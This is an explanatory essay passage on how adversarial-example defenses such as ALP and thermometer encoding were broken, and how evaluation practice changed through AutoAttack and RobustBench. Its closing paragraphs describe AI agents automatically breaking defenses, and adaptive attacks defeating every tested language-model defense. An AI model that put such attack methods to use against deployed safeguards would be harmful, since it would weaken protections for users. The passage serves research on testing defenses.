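ALP was at least the tenth defense that Anish Athalye, one of the note's three authors, helped break in 2018. By the time Google Brain proposed it that March, he and two colleagues had already described the testing mistake that made ALP look strong.

### The other broken defenses

In February, Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defenses from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defense stops gradients from guiding an attack. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

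One of them was thermometer encoding, which Ian Goodfellow had co-developed before ALP. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they computed the model's output, but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Combined with adversarial training, the defense was reported to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 8. The new attack cut that to 30%, well below the 47% that Mądry's adversarial training kept without the encoding.

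Other defenses changed each image at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solved this. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye had all helped to introduce that technique in 2017. It cut one ImageNet defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero, although the defense's developers had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible". Still other defenses passed the image through a long chain of computations, in which gradients shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

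Two of the nine defenses held up, Mądry's adversarial training and cascade adversarial training. The second already pulled the logits of clean and attacked images together, as ALP would a month later. Its developers tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of about 4, where Mądry's method kept over 70%. They also trained it partly on one-step attacks, so the low figure doesn't isolate the effect of pairing. Still, they had carefully tested an idea similar to ALP and found nothing like the gain that ALP's inventors later reported.

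That same month, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave a name to the gap between how robust a model looks and how robust it is. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack *f* as

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[W(\theta, x, y)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta_f, y)\right]$$

Here *W* is the worst-case loss from Mądry's objective, and δ_f is the change the attack finds. Obscurity is zero if the attack finds the worst permitted change, and large if it misses damaging ones. A stronger attack can put a lower bound on obscurity. For example, the released ALP model for Tiny ImageNet lost 28.2 points of accuracy when Mosbach and colleagues replaced a ten-step attack with their strongest one, so at least that much of its apparent robustness was obscurity.

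To measure the gap, Uesato and colleagues used an attack that needs no gradients. It computes the loss at two points on opposite sides of the current image, repeats this for many random directions, and uses the average difference to choose the next step. Because the two points lie some distance apart, small bumps in the loss surface affect this estimate less than they affect a gradient, which is the slope at a single point. The attack cut the accuracy of a denoising defense for ImageNet from 75% to zero at a bound of only 2. Against Mądry's adversarial training, it brought accuracy only slightly below the original 47%.

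In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini tested two defenses from a major computer-vision conference and cut the accuracy of both to 0% on ImageNet at a bound of 4 (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*). One was the same denoiser, whose developers had considered only attackers who didn't know it was there. When Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, they got their chosen class every time.

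### Masking by design and masking from training

The seven ICLR defenses masked their gradients by design, whereas ALP did so through training. The released model was an ordinary ResNet, with no step function, randomness or long loop for an attacker to work around. Athalye and colleagues had distinguished the two kinds of masking in February, and reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking by design. Their example of learned masking was one-step adversarial training.

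A tester who reads the thermometer encoding code can see that the encoding is a step function and predict that PGD will fail. ALP's code doesn't allow that prediction, because two networks with the same architecture can have very different loss surfaces. The tester has to attack the trained model and watch how the attack behaves.

The February paper had also warned against short attacks. Athalye and colleagues wrote that it is "not meaningful" to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps. A defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Andrew Ilyas, another author of the ALP note, had commented on a draft of the paper. ALP's inventors also knew the paper, since they had followed its advice on targeted attacks.

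### The 2019 guide

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, turned the experience of these failures into a guide for testing defenses. Its nine authors included people from both sides of the ALP dispute. Athalye had helped to break the defense, while Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin had helped to invent it. Much of their advice fits the case closely:

| Advice in the guide | What happened with ALP |
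|---|---|
| Run attacks until they converge, and check that doubling the steps doesn't help | The inventors' attacks took at most ten steps, and longer ones broke the released model |
| Use attacks that differ from one another and from the training attack | All eight of the inventors' attacks took one or a few gradient steps |
| Plot accuracy against the perturbation bound | Engstrom and colleagues did this from 0 to 16, and at 16 ALP had no meaningful advantage over ordinary training |
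| Release the model behind the published figures | Google Brain released different models |
| Cite the corrected figure once someone has broken a defense | Xie and colleagues still listed 27.9%, but called it disputed |

Carlini and colleagues argue that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 attack steps but not 1,000. They estimate that white-box attacks on ImageNet usually converge within 1,000 steps of size 1 at a bound of 8, though they mention one case that took a million. They cite the ALP note for the point that a very short attack can work but needs much more thought and care.

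The guide lists the note as only one of 17 papers that show poor testing, and the February paper had already recommended releasing code and trained models. So ALP didn't necessarily inspire the guide, even though the guide fits it closely.

Doubling the steps is a useful check, but only of whether a single run has finished. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs from new starting points can find adversarial examples that one long run misses. The guide also recommends random starting points and reports that using at least ten has worked well.

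Carlini and colleagues also explain how to combine the results of several attacks. Where ALP's inventors had reported the lowest accuracy under any one attack, the guide takes the worst result for each image and then averages over the images. If *c*(*a*, *x*) is 1 when the model classifies image *x* correctly under attack *a*, and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a}\, c(a, x_i) \;\le\; \min_{a}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(a, x_i)$$

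The guide's measure is on the left, and the one that ALP's inventors used is on the right. Suppose that one attack fools images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools images 4 to 7. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the inventors' measure gives 60%. The guide's measure gives 30%, because only images 8 to 10 withstand both attacks. A real attacker can try both attacks on every image, so 30% is the better estimate. Carlini and colleagues say the two measures are often very close in practice, and the eight attacks used on ALP were similar, so the choice probably made little difference.

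The advice to release trained models is practical, because the researchers who re-tested the ICLR defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Google Brain's release spared the MIT researchers the rebuilding.

Citing corrected figures is harder for ALP. In the guide's example, a defense's claimed accuracy of 99% falls to 80% under a later attack, and everyone should then cite 80%. ALP's 27.9% and 0.6% belong to different models, so the second figure doesn't correct the first. A careful paper would give both and say which model each belongs to.

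### Why a checklist isn't enough

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own checklist mechanically. A useless defense could pass every item, and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew, did not pass them all.

Something similar had already happened to a shorter list in the February paper. Athalye and colleagues had described five warning signs of masked gradients:

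- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no perturbation bound fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.
- A larger bound doesn't make attacks more successful.

They cautioned that the list might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat a defense that showed none of the signs as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in a defense that adds random noise inside the network. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with a bound of 4. Accuracy under PGD was 50.9% without the noise, and one version of the noise seemed to raise it to 60.6%. But when they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy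 fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made the network weaker. Even that figure may be too high, since their attack took only ten steps, with five restarts.

None of the five signs asks directly whether an attack ran for long enough, which was the main problem with the tests of ALP.

Attackers make mistakes too. One of the ICLR defenses, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network. The February paper reported that an attack had cut its accuracy to zero. In 2020, Guneet Dhillon, who had helped to develop the defense, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to attack it, published an erratum. When the attackers rebuilt the defense, they introduced a flaw that weakened it, and their attack didn't work on the correct version. A new attack still reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the conclusion that the defense was broken was still correct. The MIT researchers were less likely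 to make this mistake with ALP because they attacked the model its inventors had trained.

By 2020, developers were testing nearly all new defenses with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defense. The share had been close to zero in 2017 and about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defenses from major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Their attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only well-known tools. The team concluded that the problem was how researchers used those tools.

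A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Another was to give the attack the wrong goal. The fox photograph from earlier has logits of 4 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for boat. Suppose an attack is designed only to lower the fox logit. One permitted change gives 2.5, 1 and 0, and another gives 3, 3.5 and 0. The attack selects the first because 2.5 is lower than 3, but the model still classifies the photograph as a fox. The second change would have made the model classify it as a dog. Running the attack for more steps can't fix this, because it has already found the change that lowers the fox logit the most.

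Tramèr and colleagues also found that weak attacks do harm when developers use them in training, as probably happened with the released ALP model. No single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated".

### How much of the testing can be automatic?

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein took a different approach in 2020 with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a setting that testers often get wrong, and the others are FAB and Square Attack. In a large study cited in *RobustBench*, AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures that developers had published. Researchers still commonly used it in 2026, for example in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

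Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, built a public ranking of defenses on top of AutoAttack. Maksym Andriushchenko had also worked with Mosbach on retraining ALP models. In a small demonstration in the project's documentation, using 50 CIFAR-10 images, ordinary PGD left an adversarially trained model with 58% accuracy, and AutoAttack's first attack left it with 54%. The next attack ran only on the images the model still classified correctly, and lowered accuracy to 52%. Running the attacks in sequence gives the worst result for each image, as the 2019 guide recommends.

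The ranking accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and contain no optimization loop. These rules exclude most of the deliberately built-in gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues found in 2018. They wouldn't exclude an ALP model, since it is an ordinary network. The ranking relies on AutoAttack to expose masking that comes from training, as it did with the unstable TRADES networks that Li and colleagues studied.

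AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. On the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10, at a bound of 8, one model scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An adapted attack, using the same kind of gradient replacement that had broken thermometer encoding, cut its accuracy to 73.1%, and it now ranks second to a model with 73.7%. The drop of about two points was far smaller than the collapses of 2018, but it changed the order. Croce and colleagues therefore invite adaptive attacks as a supplement to the automatic ones.

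For ImageNet, the ranking uses a bound of 4, a quarter of the bound in the ALP claim. The leading models of 2023 and 2024 kept roughly 60% accuracy at that bound. That figure isn't comparable with ALP's 27.9%, because the smaller bound makes the test easier for the model, while counting any wrong class as a failure makes it harder.

AI agents now offer a way to automate the adaptive part as well. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents a defense's paper and code and asked them to produce images that fool the defense. To build the benchmark, they selected 211 papers from more than 600,000, choosing those that described suitably varied defenses with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated software or missing instructions, which supports the 2019 guide's emphasis on usable code. The 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and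 they added 24 simplified ones from a teaching course.

In the version they published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defenses and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 did only slightly better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the simplified defenses (79% against 75%), but it broke more than twice as many of the real ones (30% against 13%). Much stronger models have appeared since, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

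Carlini and colleagues caution that a defense may still work in its best form even if an attack breaks its implementation in the benchmark, since they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

These results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, though in 2025 the agents still failed on most real defenses. Even partial success would be useful, because few people do this work by hand. The 2019 guide estimated that only one paper re-tested old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones, and researchers seldom get much credit for a paper that breaks a single defense, such as the ALP note.

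Defenses for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 of them, and none held up against strong adaptive attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invented better attacks on such models than earlier automated methods did, and proposes such attacks as the minimum test for any new defense.
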